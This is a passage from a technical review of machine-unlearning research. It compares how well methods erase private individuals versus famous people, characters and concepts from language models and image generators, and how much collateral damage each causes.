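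Researchers usually use TOFU's invented authors to represent private people. These authors have no celebrity relatives and no web pages, which makes them convenient to study. But researchers fine-tune the model on them just before trying to erase them, which can make them much easier to erase than a real person whose details the model learned in pretraining. Because they are published authors, their biographies also resemble those of minor public figures more than the records of someone who wants an address removed.

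### Invented identity numbers and postcodes

Hu, Tian and colleagues write that no public dataset of real private information exists for unlearning, largely because privacy law prevents researchers from using or releasing one. So they invented 400 people and gave each a year of birth, a blood type, a Canadian postcode and a social insurance number. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B on 6,400 questions and answers until DeepSeek reproduced every answer word for word. Then they erased one kind of fact at a time, either blood types or birth years for 20 people, or postcodes or insurance numbers for five.

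Gradient ascent and two variants of it appeared to work very well on ordinary questions. One variant got a perfect forgetting score on postcodes because the model answered with nonsense. But anyone with the weights can also inspect the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, and the researchers used these to recover nearly all of the postcodes. Refusal training hid the data even less securely.

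To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers ran the same recovery procedure on a model that had never seen the erased records. Its answers were around chance level, so the recovered postcodes must have come from information left in the unlearned models. Postcodes were harder to recover after unlearning with NPO, but traces remained, as a set of candidate postcodes drawn from that model came closer to the truth than an equally large set of random ones.

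Hu, Tian and colleagues also found that the settings that resisted recovery often substantially damaged the model's other abilities. The training itself probably caused this general harm, as it does when it penalises ordinary words. Links to other subjects can hardly explain the damage, because random numbers have no such links.

These models had memorised every record perfectly, which is unlikely to happen with most real people's data. The recovery rates may therefore be higher than they would be for a postcode that a model partly learned from one web page. Even so, a low-profile person's data can survive an erasure that looks complete.

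### Real e-mail addresses

Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov (2024), in *REVS*, erased real personal data. They searched 15,000 sentences from the Pile, a public training dataset, and found 205 e-mail addresses that Llama-3-8B had memorised, meaning that the model produced each one correctly when given the text that preceded it in the dataset.

Their method looks for the few units in the model that most promote the tokens of an address and edits those units to make the tokens less likely. It targets only the two rarest tokens in each address, because an address is unusable with a piece missing. The researchers erased 50 addresses at a time and averaged the results over six random selections.

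The researchers scored forgetting by how far the better-hidden of the two tokens had dropped in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. A score of 100 means the token was no longer among the 100 most likely. REVS scored 59.7, so on average the token still ranked about 60th. The address is therefore hard to obtain with a single question, but it is far from removed.

General knowledge hardly suffered, with MMLU accuracy falling from 62.2% to 61.8% and accuracy on a test of school mathematics falling from 48.0% to 47.5%. But the model could still complete only 66% of the other memorised addresses, and with six competing methods that share was between 20% and 51%. Erasing one person's address clearly affected other people's, even though private facts may have no logical connection. The addresses have the same format and follow similar phrases, which may be enough for an edit to spread.

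This kind of damage matters less than it would for a celebrity. Few users would miss a stranger's e-mail address, and the stranger might want it removed too. The damage would matter if the other addresses belonged to companies or public offices.

Ashuach and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on invented social security numbers and then erased them. REVS did far better on these than on the real addresses, with a forgetting score of 98.9. A method called Max-Entropy did far worse, scoring 5.2 on the invented numbers and 69.8 on the real addresses. The two kinds of data differ in other ways too, but the reversal suggests that tests on invented data may not show which method will work best for real people.

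REVS comes closest to the case of a private person who wants their data erased. It still differs considerably from that case, because the researchers chose addresses that the model already reproduced exactly. These addresses may have appeared many times in the training data, and some of their owners may have public roles.

### ShadowBench and questions without names

Maharjan and Liu asked whether a model that has unlearned a person can still answer questions that describe the person without a name. Each question gives one fact about "the subject" and four further statements, and the model must choose the statement about the same person, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. For example, if the question describes the founder of Blue Origin, the right option might describe the founder of Amazon. The wrong options describe people of the same gender, field and level of fame, from roughly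 the same period.

They ranked people within each field by a score weighted 50% on page views, 30% on reference counts and 20% on page length. The popular group came from the top tenth and the obscure group from the bottom tenth of those with enough text.

To compare the groups, they applied NPO with a retain term to Qwen3-8B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. They used only questions that the original model had answered correctly, so its score before unlearning was 100%. They also counted how often the person's name appeared in the reasoning.

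| Field | Popular: correct answers | Popular: name in reasoning | Obscure: correct answers | Obscure: name in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 64.9% | 92.2% | 90.0% | 0% |
| Tennis | 79.0% | 74.0% | 60.0% | 0% |
| Acting | 36.6% | 76.7% | 62.5% | 0% |

Maharjan and Liu conclude that unlearning failed for both groups. When the subject is famous, the model identifies the person and uses the name to find the answer, but they argue that it connects the facts directly when the subject is obscure. They consider this direct connection the more serious privacy risk, because a filter that looks for forbidden names would not detect it.

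The result for popular people is fairly convincing. A model that names Elon Musk in 92% of its reasoning has plainly not forgotten him. Naming the subject also seems to help the model answer. When the researchers took 50 questions that Qwen had answered correctly and told it not to mention the subject's name while reasoning, accuracy fell from 100% to 63%. The actors are a partial exception, since the model usually named them but then chose the right option only 36.6% of the time. It could still recognise them but had apparently lost many of the connections between facts about them.

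The unlearning also damaged knowledge it was not meant to remove. In Qwen, NPO reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers from 0.31 to 0.11 on direct questions about Musk, and from 0.27 to 0.10 on material the model was supposed to keep. In Llama-3-8B, gradient ascent and gradient difference almost eliminated Musk's name from the reasoning, but the model also lost about half of its correct answers about his neighbours.

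The results for obscure people are much harder to interpret. The paper does not state how many people or questions each row covers. The row for popular technologists is identical to the result for Musk alone, so it covers only him, and the other rows may also cover one person each. The scores for obscure people could come from as few as ten questions in technology, five in tennis and eight in acting. Those counts would be plausible for one person per field, because obscure people had only about 8 to 11 questions each on average before the researchers dropped those that Qwen got wrong. If the tennis score means three right out of five, someone guessing at random would do at least as well about one time in ten. If the technology score means nine right out of ten, it would be extremely unlikely to result from guessing.

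Scoring above chance still doesn't show that the model knows anything about the person. The next table gives Qwen's accuracy on the full set of questions before any unlearning, with and without the name put back in.

| Field | Popular: with name | Popular: without name | Obscure: with name | Obscure: without name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 74.5% | 62.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Tennis | 58.0% | 47.8% | 56.6% | 53.6% |
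| Acting | 54.1% | 44.0% | 40.3% | 41.0% |

Including the person's name raised scores by 10 to 12 points for popular people and by at most 3 for obscure ones. For obscure technologists it made no difference. If Qwen had learned much about the obscure people, their names should have helped more. It may instead have matched clues in the wording, such as a description of a chip designer and an option that mentions semiconductors. Unlearning one person would, and should, leave that general ability intact. Hu, Tian and colleagues tested for this with their invented records by giving the same questions to a model that was never trained on them, but ShadowBench has no such control.

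The complete absence of obscure people's names is ambiguous for a different reason. Maharjan and Liu don't report how often the model named these people before unlearning. They describe keeping only questions that the original model answered by explicitly identifying the subject. If they followed that rule for obscure people, the names went from always appearing to never appearing, and NPO suppressed them perfectly. But they also explain the absence by saying that the model knows too little about these people to produce a name, in which case it may never have named them.

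ShadowBench therefore gives good evidence that a model's knowledge of a popular person can survive unlearning, but very little evidence about whether its knowledge of obscure people survives. It also doesn't report how erasing the obscure people affected the rest of the model's knowledge.

### A single mention can be enough

A model may retain nothing about a person mentioned once in its training text, or it may memorise the passage word for word. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) lists earlier studies in which attackers extracted phone numbers, e-mail addresses, private clinical notes and random 128-bit identifiers from language models, and a model could not have produced such an identifier by chance.

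*What Should LLMs Forget? Quantifying Personal Data in LLMs for Right-to-Be-Forgotten Requests* (Staufer, 2025) cites research in which exact memorisation was more likely for rare sequences, especially those with little context. This seems to conflict with the finding that repetition strengthens knowledge, and with Staufer's own tests on 200 people and 15 models, in which models had memorised more about people with a larger web presence. The findings may concern different things, since a model can memorise an odd string of characters without being able to answer questions about the person it relates to. A passage published once may also occur several times in the training data, because web datasets contain copies of pages and developers sometimes train on the same text more than once. Staufer notes that removing duplicates greatly reduces memorisation.

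A memorised passage should in one respect be easy to erase, because there is only one wording to cover, but it may be harder to find. Ashuach and colleagues obtained e-mail addresses by giving the model the words that originally preceded them. Someone who asks for an address directly might get a refusal or a wrong answer and conclude that the model has nothing to erase.

### Erasure starts with a list of the facts

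Every method described so far requires a forget set, meaning the information to be erased. A celebrity's Wikipedia page provides one, and Jin and colleagues had the model write the forget set itself. For a private person, somebody first has to compile the address, employer and medical history.

Staufer's study shows how a developer might do this. It covers 243 kinds of facts about people, including hair colour, blood type and criminal convictions. For each one, the method puts the true value and a set of false ones into the same sentences. The fact counts as memorised if the model assigns the true value the highest probability, after a correction for how common the values and similar names are. The developer needs the true values to run the test, so a person who wants a model to hold less information about them might have to give the company more than the model held.

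The alternative is to search the training data, which works poorly for people. The *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) from Ireland's Data Protection Commission describes a person who asked OpenAI in 2023 for a copy of all their personal data used in training. OpenAI replied that its training data has no index of people, and that it could search for a verified identifier such as an e-mail address but would not find everything related to the person that way. It found no instance of the complainant's e-mail address and promised to filter their verified data out of future training. The search would have missed a page that gave the person's name and employer but no e-mail address.

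Building the forget set from the model's own answers is also riskier for a private person than for a celebrity. If the model has learned little about someone, it may generate false statements about them, which would then fill the forget set.

### Invented claims

Some of the most serious complaints concern statements that were never true. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy organisation noyb (2025) filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom it describes as a "regular person" with no public role. When Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered with a false story in which he had murdered two of his sons and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The story correctly gave his home town, Trondheim, and the number of sons he has.

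noyb asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune the model so that it stopped producing inaccurate results about him. It is unclear what there would be to remove from the weights. Probably no text in the training data accused Holmen of anything. A model that knows almost nothing about a name can still produce a fluent biography by combining common patterns, such as how news reports describe a crime. If that happened here, the false conviction existed only as a likely continuation of the question. Unlearning could make that continuation less likely, but another invention might take its place.

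The model may have got Holmen's home town and number of sons right because it had memorised them, in which case there was something to remove. It may also have guessed, since Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities and plenty of families have three sons. A single answer can't show which happened, but repeated questions about Holmen and about invented people with similar names might.

In another case, the model probably did store an association. As heise online reports in *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, ChatGPT presented a long-serving court reporter as the perpetrator of crimes he had written about. His name would have appeared beside those crimes in genuine articles, so the model correctly connected him to them but got his role wrong. To break the connection, a developer would have to erase the true fact that he covered the trials.

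The Holmen complaint was still pending in late November 2026, according to noyb's case page, which listed Ireland's regulator as now in charge and had logged no update since June 2025. ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer after OpenAI gave it web search, according to noyb's account in TRT World's *ChatGPT cooks up 'horror story', faces complaint*, but noyb maintains that the false information remains in the system. A search result can correct an answer without changing the model's weights, so the improvement doesn't show whether the weights still contain the false information.

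Unlearning could create new false claims. Turning Harry Potter into a British actor did no harm because he is fictional, but an equally fluent replacement for a private person's biography might give them somebody else's career, illness or conviction. For a real person, a refusal is safer than a plausible false answer, even if it removes no information from the model.

### Damage from one erasure and from thousands

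Erasing one private person from a model probably does little collateral damage that users would notice. Private facts have few links to other knowledge, a small forget set needs little training, and general abilities barely changed when Ashuach and colleagues erased 50 real addresses at once. The evidence for this is indirect, because none of these studies erased all of a model's information about a real private individual and then checked for other losses.

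Complete removal remains unproven. Hu, Tian and colleagues recovered data that had seemed gone, and REVS made the real addresses less likely to appear in the model's output but did not eliminate them.

A provider would also have to deal with many requests. Staufer reports that Google receives an average of 47,000 requests a month to remove web addresses from its search results, 84% of them (about 39,000) from private individuals. If AI companies received even a small fraction of that number, damage too small to detect after one erasure could add up. None of these experiments tested erasure on that scale.

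## Does the same difference appear in image generators?

Erasing a subject from an image generator often makes the model worse at drawing similar subjects. The studies described here did not test whether fame increases this damage, because they erased only people the model could already draw recognisably. They show that a celebrity's face can be easy to erase, sometimes in under two minutes of computing.

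### How a name leads to a face

A text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture remains. A text encoder turns each word of the prompt into a vector called an embedding. Cross-attention layers use these embeddings to guide the picture, so the name in "a photo of Bill Clinton" influences the area where the face is forming. The model learned to connect the name with the face from captioned photographs.

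Concept erasure usually changes these layers so that the name produces something generic. Developers can fine-tune the model to respond to the name as the original model responded to a substitute, such as "a photo", while keeping its other responses the same. They can also use a closed-form edit, which calculates the new weights directly from a formula.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MACE*, combined the two. Their closed-form step replaces a matrix $W$, which reads the prompt, with the matrix $W'$ that minimises:

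$$\sum_i \lVert W'f_i - Wg_i\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j \lVert W'p_j - Wp_j\rVert^2$$

Each $f_i$ is the embedding of a word in a prompt about the target, and $g_i$ is the embedding of the same word when a generic term replaces the target's name. The $p_j$ are embeddings whose effect should stay the same, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the edit protects them. MACE applies this step to the words around the name because the encoder mixes information about the name into their embeddings. For example, Lu and colleagues could generate an image of a puppy from the embedding of the prompt's end marker alone. An earlier method, Unified Concept Editing (UCE), makes a similar edit to the name itself.

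For an edit to a single embedding $f$, the solution moves the output for any other embedding $q$ by this share of the intended change:

$$s(q) = \frac{f^\top P^{-1}q}{\lambda + f^\top P^{-1}f}, \quad \text{where } P = \sum_j p_jp_j^\top$$

Apart from $\lambda$, this has the same form as the spill that Hu, Cao and colleagues derived for language models. It has no term for fame, so a celebrity's popularity could matter only by affecting the embeddings.

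Suppose the target name and a neighbouring name have embeddings of length 1 with a dot product of 0.6, $P$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The edit moves the target 67% of the way to its substitute and shifts the neighbour by 40% of that full distance. Adding the neighbour to the protected embeddings reduces its shift to 23%, but the target then moves only 62% of the way.

MACE then fine-tunes a small set of extra weights for each celebrity, using eight generated pictures. These weights weaken the name's influence on the part of the picture that shows the person. The training concentrates on the later denoising steps because in the early steps a portrait is a vague outline that could become anyone, so changes there could affect every celebrity named Bill.

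### Erasing one celebrity and a hundred

Lu and colleagues chose 200 celebrities whose generated portraits a face-recognition program could identify with over 99% accuracy. They erased 100 of these celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 image generator that many later studies also use. The program's recognition rate fell from 96.5% to 4.3% for the erased celebrities and from 93.9% to 84.6% for the other 100.

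That result depended on the details of the method. A version that averaged the extra weights and trained on all denoising steps equally reduced recognition of the erased celebrities to 0.1%, but recognition of those meant to be kept fell to 32.2%. Shared names also caused problems: Bill Murray was hard to preserve because Bill Clinton was among those erased. This overlap doesn't depend on fame, since an obscure person named Bill would share the name too.

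Erasure is easier to check in an image generator than in a language model, because a face-recognition program can check a portrait directly. Choi and colleagues wrote an average of about 780 question-answer pairs for each famous person they erased from a language model. But the face-recognition program counts any unrecognisable picture as a successful erasure. Lu and colleagues found that Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), an older fine-tuning method, often erased celebrities by producing pictures without a human face.

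The check also can't show whether the model's weights still encode the face. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) points out that many methods mainly break the link between a name and a picture. The parts of the model that draw the face may still work.

Wei and colleagues erased 50 celebrities one at a time, and also erased objects and art styles. When given a celebrity's name, the original model drew a recognisable likeness in about 90% of pictures. After erasure with ESD, UCE or MACE, that fell to at most 3.2%. The researchers then asked for other subjects of the same type, some chosen at random and some for their similarity to the target. The table shows the percentage of pictures in which the requested subject was recognisable.

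| Erased subject | Other subjects tested | Original | ESD | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity | Random | 78.7 | 78.1 | 86.6 | 89.9 |
| Celebrity | Similar | 82.2 | 68.6 | 81.4 | 89.5 |
| Object | Random | 94.4 | 87.8 | 93.4 | 91.6 |
| Object | Similar | 94.5 | 74.6 | 86.0 | 79.4 |
| Art style | Random | 67.5 | 31.3 | 39.7 | 62.4 |
| Art style | Similar | 68.7 | 20.0 | 30.2 | 58.1 |

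The celebrity rows seem to show very little damage, but two of the methods made random celebrities easier to recognise than before erasure. Wei and colleagues don't explain this. Erasure may have made the model produce plainer portraits that are easier for the recognition program to identify, which could hide some of the damage.

Comparing similar subjects with random ones partly corrects for this. In the original model, similar celebrities scored 3.5 points higher than random ones. After ESD, they scored 9.5 points lower than random ones, a shift of 13 points, which is almost the same as for objects. The shift was about 9 points with UCE and 4 with MACE. Resemblance therefore matters for faces, but faces did not appear unusually vulnerable in this test.

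That is somewhat surprising, because researchers often expect faces to be hard to erase. According to *T2VUnlearning* (2025), a study of video generators, erasing one face is more likely to affect others because faces resemble one another more than objects do.

### Fame or resemblance?

The best evidence that damage depends on resemblance comes from objects and art styles. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on 25 objects in five groups, such as dogs, vehicles and musical instruments. The researchers erased one object at a time and generated 500 pictures of each of the others. Erasing the English springer, a breed of dog, damaged pictures of the other breeds but left those of most vehicles and buildings intact.

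The two exceptions were oboes and bell cotes (small structures that hold church bells), which the model got worse at drawing whatever the researchers erased. Before any erasure, it drew these two correctly only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for other objects. Erasing Taylor Swift or Van Gogh also did little harm to the other 23 objects.

Concepts the model had learned poorly were therefore more easily damaged when the researchers erased something else. If the same is true of faces, erasing a film star would do the most damage to the model's images of lesser-known actors who look like the star. The fame of the people who remain could then matter even if that of the erased person does not. Bui and colleagues didn't test this, since none of the concepts they checked for damage were people.

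They also found that redirecting a name to a closely related one, such as one spaniel breed to another, preserved other concepts better than redirecting it to an empty prompt. This is awkward to apply to real people, because the closest substitute for a politician may be another politician. The model would then generate the second politician's face when given the first one's name.

In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) compared five erasure methods on animals, artists, everyday objects and pairs such as lock and key. After they erased an artist, a classifier correctly identified between 23% and 61% of pictures in a similar artist's style, depending on the method, down from 69%. After they erased an animal, the figure for similar-looking animals fell from 85% to between 64% and 83%. UCE did the least damage in both cases, but it left the erased animal recognisable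 in 42% of pictures.

The researchers tried to protect similar subjects by adding them to the retain set. After they erased "cat", adding animals such as tigers and panthers improved pictures of them, although some distortions remained. Cats also gradually started to reappear. The closed-form example above has the same trade-off, since protecting an overlapping neighbour also weakens the erasure.

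Erasing one ordinary object from an image generator can severely damage its ability to produce another. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that erasing "cup" lowered accuracy on "wine glass" from over 90% to under 50% with every method tested. Neither object is famous the way a celebrity is, so this kind of damage can occur without fame.

Tests on real people are consistent with resemblance playing a role, but they are much smaller. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) describes an experiment that erased Bruce Lee and measured how far pictures of four other celebrities drifted. With an older method, the drift score was 13.1 for Tom Cruise and 5.1 to 6.7 for the other three, all women. With the paper's own method, it was 5.9 for Cruise and 3.3 to 5.1 for the women. Cruise's pictures may have drifted more because he and Lee are both men, but four people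 are too few to establish a pattern.

None of these image studies compared famous people with obscure ones. Lu and colleagues required near-perfect recognition, and Wei and colleagues discarded celebrities whom the model couldn't draw reliably. Krishnan and colleagues varied how often each person appeared in a language model's training data, but none of the image studies did this.

*Erasing with Precision* (2025) offers the closest evidence, though it is only a hint. It found that most methods could erase proper nouns but sometimes failed to erase common nouns such as "cat" and "dog". Cats and dogs presumably appear in far more training pictures than any celebrity, so frequency could be the reason. But the reason could also be that "dog" covers hundreds of breeds and many other words, whereas a celebrity's name refers to one person.

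Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning*, write that they know of no standard benchmark for erasing one person while preserving related people, such as Barack Obama and Joe Biden. Their own method leaves the image model's weights alone. It represents each word of the prompt as a list of features, $z$, and finds a direction, $d$, that separates prompts about the target from other prompts. It then edits the features:

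$$z' = z - s\max\bigl(0,\,(z-\mu)\cdot d\bigr)\,d$$

Here $\mu$ is the average for other prompts and $s$ sets the strength, from 0 to 1. A word that doesn't point towards the target stays unchanged, so a prompt about Biden changes only where it resembles prompts about Obama. The researchers report that, of the seven methods they tested, this one best balanced erasing the target with preserving others. However, the method only suppresses the target, and anyone who controls the software can switch it off.

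### Private people and uploaded photographs

Image generators may never have learned the faces of many private individuals, which would leave nothing to erase. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many training pictures of a person a model needs before it can draw a recognisable likeness from the name. They studied 400 celebrities and 400 politicians whose frequency in the training data varied widely. They generated 1,000 pictures of each person and looked for the number of training pictures at which the likeness suddenly improved.

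For Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5, that point was 234 pictures for politicians and 364 for celebrities. For version 2.1, it was 369 and 527. Fifteen people who rated a sample of the pictures largely agreed with the estimate for celebrities. The threshold may be lower for politicians because more of their photographs showed them alone.

These figures are rough averages and may not hold for a particular person. Only 172 pictures were captioned with the actor Thandiwe Newton's name in that spelling, but over 12,000 more were captioned "Thandie Newton", which would explain why the model drew a fairly good likeness of her. Cacee Cobb appeared in 706 pictures but was alone in only six, and the model drew her poorly. The study measured recognisable likenesses, not whether a model can reproduce a particular training photograph.

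Even so, a person with a dozen photographs online is probably well below the threshold, whereas language models can sometimes memorise a private detail from a single passage. A comparison of famous and obscure people would therefore have to include only people above the threshold, for example some with 1,000 pictures and others with 50,000. Verma and colleagues' counts would make such a test possible, but the researchers did not erase anyone from a model.

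A private person may face a greater risk from portrait generators that work from an uploaded photograph. The user supplies the face, so the model doesn't need to have learned it, and breaking the link between a name and a face does not protect that person. *IREU* (2026) describes a method that retrains only the part of the system that reads the photograph, so that generated pictures of a protected person look like someone else. *PIU* (2026) addresses a similar problem in systems that receive a face as a set of numbers.

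Both methods work only for a specified face, so a private person would have to give the provider a photograph or numerical description of their face. They also suppress a likeness that the user supplies rather than removing one from the weights. A provider's rules on depicting real people may therefore protect a private person more than erasure does.

### Characters are more than their names

A fictional character is harder to separate from related concepts than a face is. A superhero may share a costume style with a whole genre, and a cartoon animal may share a drawing style with the rest of its cast. Text-to-image models can also draw some characters from a general description without the name, so erasing only the name doesn't fully remove them. Erasing everything in the description also makes the model worse at drawing the rest of the genre.

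Wei and colleagues' results show how much this depends on the type of subject. Even before erasure, the model drew the right celebrity from a written description in fewer than 8% of pictures, compared with over 70% for objects. After MACE erased an object, the object still appeared in about 30% of pictures from long descriptions, compared with 1.4% when the prompt named it. The study covered brand logos but no fictional characters. Characters with a distinctive costume or shape may behave more like objects than faces.

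*Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) explains why adding reference pictures to the erasure doesn't fully solve the problem. Pictures can cover aspects of a concept that words miss, but they can also make the method suppress unrelated things with a similar shape or pose. For a franchise, that could include other works in the same style and costumes that ordinary people wear.

Using a broader range of text prompts may help. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) reports an experiment that erased ten celebrities at once, using up to 20 sets of prompts for each instead of the name alone. The wider range improved both erasure and the preservation of 15 other celebrities. This is a little like including many wordings of a fact in a language model's forget set, but the celebrity results don't show how well it would work for an entire fictional world.

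*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) covers ten celebrities alongside ten characters and other commercial properties. It uses about 10,000 varied prompts for each target and also tests whether erasure holds in five other languages. To detect collateral damage, it checks whether the generator can still draw the 100 dictionary words that a separate model rated as closest to each target. The paper's example of such damage is Minnie Mouse disappearing along with Mickey.

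No method was best on every test. Comparisons between characters and celebrities need some caution, because the program that recognised celebrities was about 98% accurate, while the one that recognised characters was only about 83% accurate on a set of Disney characters. When a character seems to have been removed, the program may sometimes just have failed to recognise it.

If the developer wants to erase the whole franchise, only damage to concepts outside it matters, such as mice, cartoons and red shorts. Moon and colleagues' dictionary words cover some of these concepts.

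### From words to pictures and back

Some models can answer questions about pictures as well as text, so they can recognise a person from either a name or a photograph. In *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether unlearning a subject in either text or pictures also works in the other. They chose 250 people, landmarks, films and other subjects that the models knew both by name and by sight. For each fact about a subject, they wrote one question that named the subject and another that showed a picture of it.

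They then trained the models to forget the facts, using either text alone or text with pictures. The table shows the percentage of questions Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly before and after the researchers updated all its weights with NPO, an unlearning method.

| Unlearning material | Questions | Facts about targets | Facts about related subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Text | 85.1 | 82.3 |
| None | Pictures | 82.6 | 80.8 |
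| Text | Text | 49.8 | 67.4 |
| Text | Pictures | 71.0 | 68.9 |
| Text with pictures | Pictures | 45.2 | 66.1 |
| Text with pictures | Text | 62.9 | 69.8 |

Forgetting carried over only partly between text and pictures, and less from text to pictures than from pictures to text. After text-only unlearning, the model gave a "don't know" response when asked by name where Taylor Swift was born, but answered correctly when given her picture. The same imbalance appeared with all four unlearning methods.

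The damage to related subjects carried over to picture questions more fully than the forgetting did. Text-only unlearning with NPO lowered scores on text questions by 35 points for the targets and 15 for related subjects, but it lowered both by about 12 points on picture questions. With gradient ascent, scores on picture questions fell by 17 points for related subjects and only 8 for the targets. A provider that tested only text questions would therefore overestimate the forgetting and miss that, on picture questions, related subjects lost about as much as the targets, or more.

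One possible explanation is that a photograph reaches the stored facts by a route that text-only training leaves mostly intact, while the general harm from training affects every route. Liu, Chen and colleagues didn't test this directly. They also couldn't compare famous subjects with obscure ones, because they excluded any subject the models failed to recognise.

These models take images as input but don't generate them, so the results are weak evidence about image generators. If a chatbot sends drawing requests to a separate image generator, the two don't share weights, so the provider would have to erase a celebrity from both.

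## Can better methods remove a famous subject cleanly?

Better methods can reduce the damage from removing a famous subject, but no method can avoid all of it. Part of the damage is technical, because the model stores the subject in structure that it also uses for other knowledge, and erasing the subject disturbs that knowledge. For example, removing Barack Obama might make a model forget where Joe Biden was born. Biden's birthplace has nothing to do with Obama, so a better method could in principle preserve it.

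The rest comes from a logical limit, because some facts about other people contain the target or imply something about it. A model that knows whom Donald Trump succeeded as president in 2017 knows something about Obama, so it can't keep that fact and forget Obama completely. Similarly, Heath Ledger won an Oscar for playing the Joker, Batman's enemy, so a model that lost every trace of Batman would also lose part of Ledger's biography.

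### Six facts about a presidency

Suppose a provider has to remove Obama's presidency from a model that knows these six facts:

| | Fact | What should happen to it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Obama was president from January 2009 to January 2017. | Must go |
| B | Obama succeeded George W. Bush in January 2009. | Disputed |
| C | Trump succeeded Obama in January 2017. | Disputed |
| D | Michelle Obama is married to Barack Obama. | Disputed |
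| E | Michelle Obama was first lady, as the president's wife, from January 2009 to January 2017. | Disputed |
| F | Michelle Obama wrote *Becoming*. | May stay |

If the provider erases only A, anyone can still work it out from B and C, or from D and E. To prevent this, the provider must also erase one fact from each pair. That gives four choices, and logic doesn't determine which is best. Each removes a fact about Bush or Trump and another about Michelle Obama.

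If the request covers everything about Barack Obama, B, C and D must be removed, since each is partly about him. The provider could keep half of B and half of C, so that the model can still give the dates when Bush left office and Trump took office. The eight-year gap would still show that somebody was missing, and E would suggest his surname.

Retraining from scratch has the same limit. A model trained without any article about Obama could still learn facts about him from articles about Bush and Trump. The problem grows with fame, because famous people appear in many other people's biographies, while a private person's postcode rarely appears in anyone else's.

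A request to erase one topic about a famous person, instead of everything about them, involves far fewer facts about other people. A model can lose Steve Jobs's medical history, for example, and still know who founded Apple. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) tests such requests, including that one and one to erase Britney Spears's conservatorship. It sorts the questions a model should still answer by how close they are in meaning to the erased topic.

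### When a fact must not be deducible

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, turned this problem into a formal test. Let $K$ be the facts a model knows, $U$ the facts it loses, and $R$ a set of logical rules. The deductive closure, $\Omega$, contains every fact in a collection along with everything that follows from those facts under the rules. A model has deeply unlearned a target fact $k$ if:

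$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\; R)$$

A minimal set is a group of facts whose loss achieves this, with none lost unnecessarily. In the Obama example, A, B and D form one such set. Wu and colleagues score a method's recall as the largest share it erased of any minimal set. If a method erases only A and B, its recall is two thirds, and A still follows from D and E. They also measure accuracy, the share of facts outside the best-matching minimal set that the model still knows.

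These two scores roughly separate the two limits. Recall shows whether a method erased the facts it logically had to erase, while low accuracy shows that it did more damage than was logically necessary.

Wu and colleagues built a test set of 100 invented people, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules such as "if B's father is A, then A's child is B". More than half of the facts had between 6 and 17 minimal sets, so a method usually had several ways to succeed. They then tried gradient ascent, NPO and two other methods on four language models. The methods could erase a target fact without much other damage. But when they also made that one fact impossible to deduce, they erased over 20% of the irrelevant facts. Most of that loss must be technical, since the minimal sets don't include those facts.

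The methods did better on larger models. Wu and colleagues think larger models capture the connections between facts better, so that erasing one fact also weakens the facts that imply it.

To limit the extra damage, a provider can choose which supporting facts to erase. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, do this with facts from Harry Potter. A model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can still deduce it if it knows that Arthur Weasley is the father of both. The researchers question the model about the people involved and also read names from its internal states, which reveals connections missing from its answers. They discard any chain of facts that doesn't imply the target fact. Then, among the groups of facts whose removal would break every remaining chain, they choose the one in which the model has the least total confidence.

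In the Obama example, suppose the model's confidence is 0.95 in B, 0.90 in C, 0.99 in D and 0.80 in E. Erasing C and E gives the lowest total confidence among the erased facts, 1.70. The model would keep Bush's successor and lose Trump's predecessor only because its confidence in the latter was slightly lower. Users may care more about a fact in which the model has less confidence.

Wang and colleagues tested the approach on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. They report much deeper forgetting than when they erased only the targets, without the collapse in other abilities that could follow from erasing every supporting fact. The search took about 80 seconds per target fact. The ELUDe researchers wrote roughly 780 question-answer pairs for each celebrity, so the search would take about 17 hours per celebrity. That is feasible, but the search can miss chains, so it can't guarantee that a fact has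 become impossible to deduce.

Deducing removed facts from the ones that remain matters less when the target is the whole Harry Potter franchise, because facts about Arthur Weasley's children, for example, also belong in the forget set. The facts whose removal is disputed are then mostly about actors, film locations and the author.

### Adjusting the effort to popularity

An unlearning run usually applies one learning rate to the whole forget set. If the set mixes well-known and obscure facts, a rate high enough to erase the well-known ones may keep changing the weights long after the obscure ones have gone. The UNLamb researchers' proposal to adjust the rate to a fact's popularity would address this. A similar approach is to give each fact its own weight in the forget loss:

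$$L_{\text{forget}} = \sum_i w_i\, \ell_i$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the forget loss for fact $i$, and $w_i$ is larger for more popular facts. This could prevent the damage from overtraining on obscure facts, but the well-known facts would still need as much training as before. With NPO in UNLamb, popular facts already caused about as much damage per unit of forgetting as rare ones, so reweighting wouldn't have reduced the damage from erasing them.

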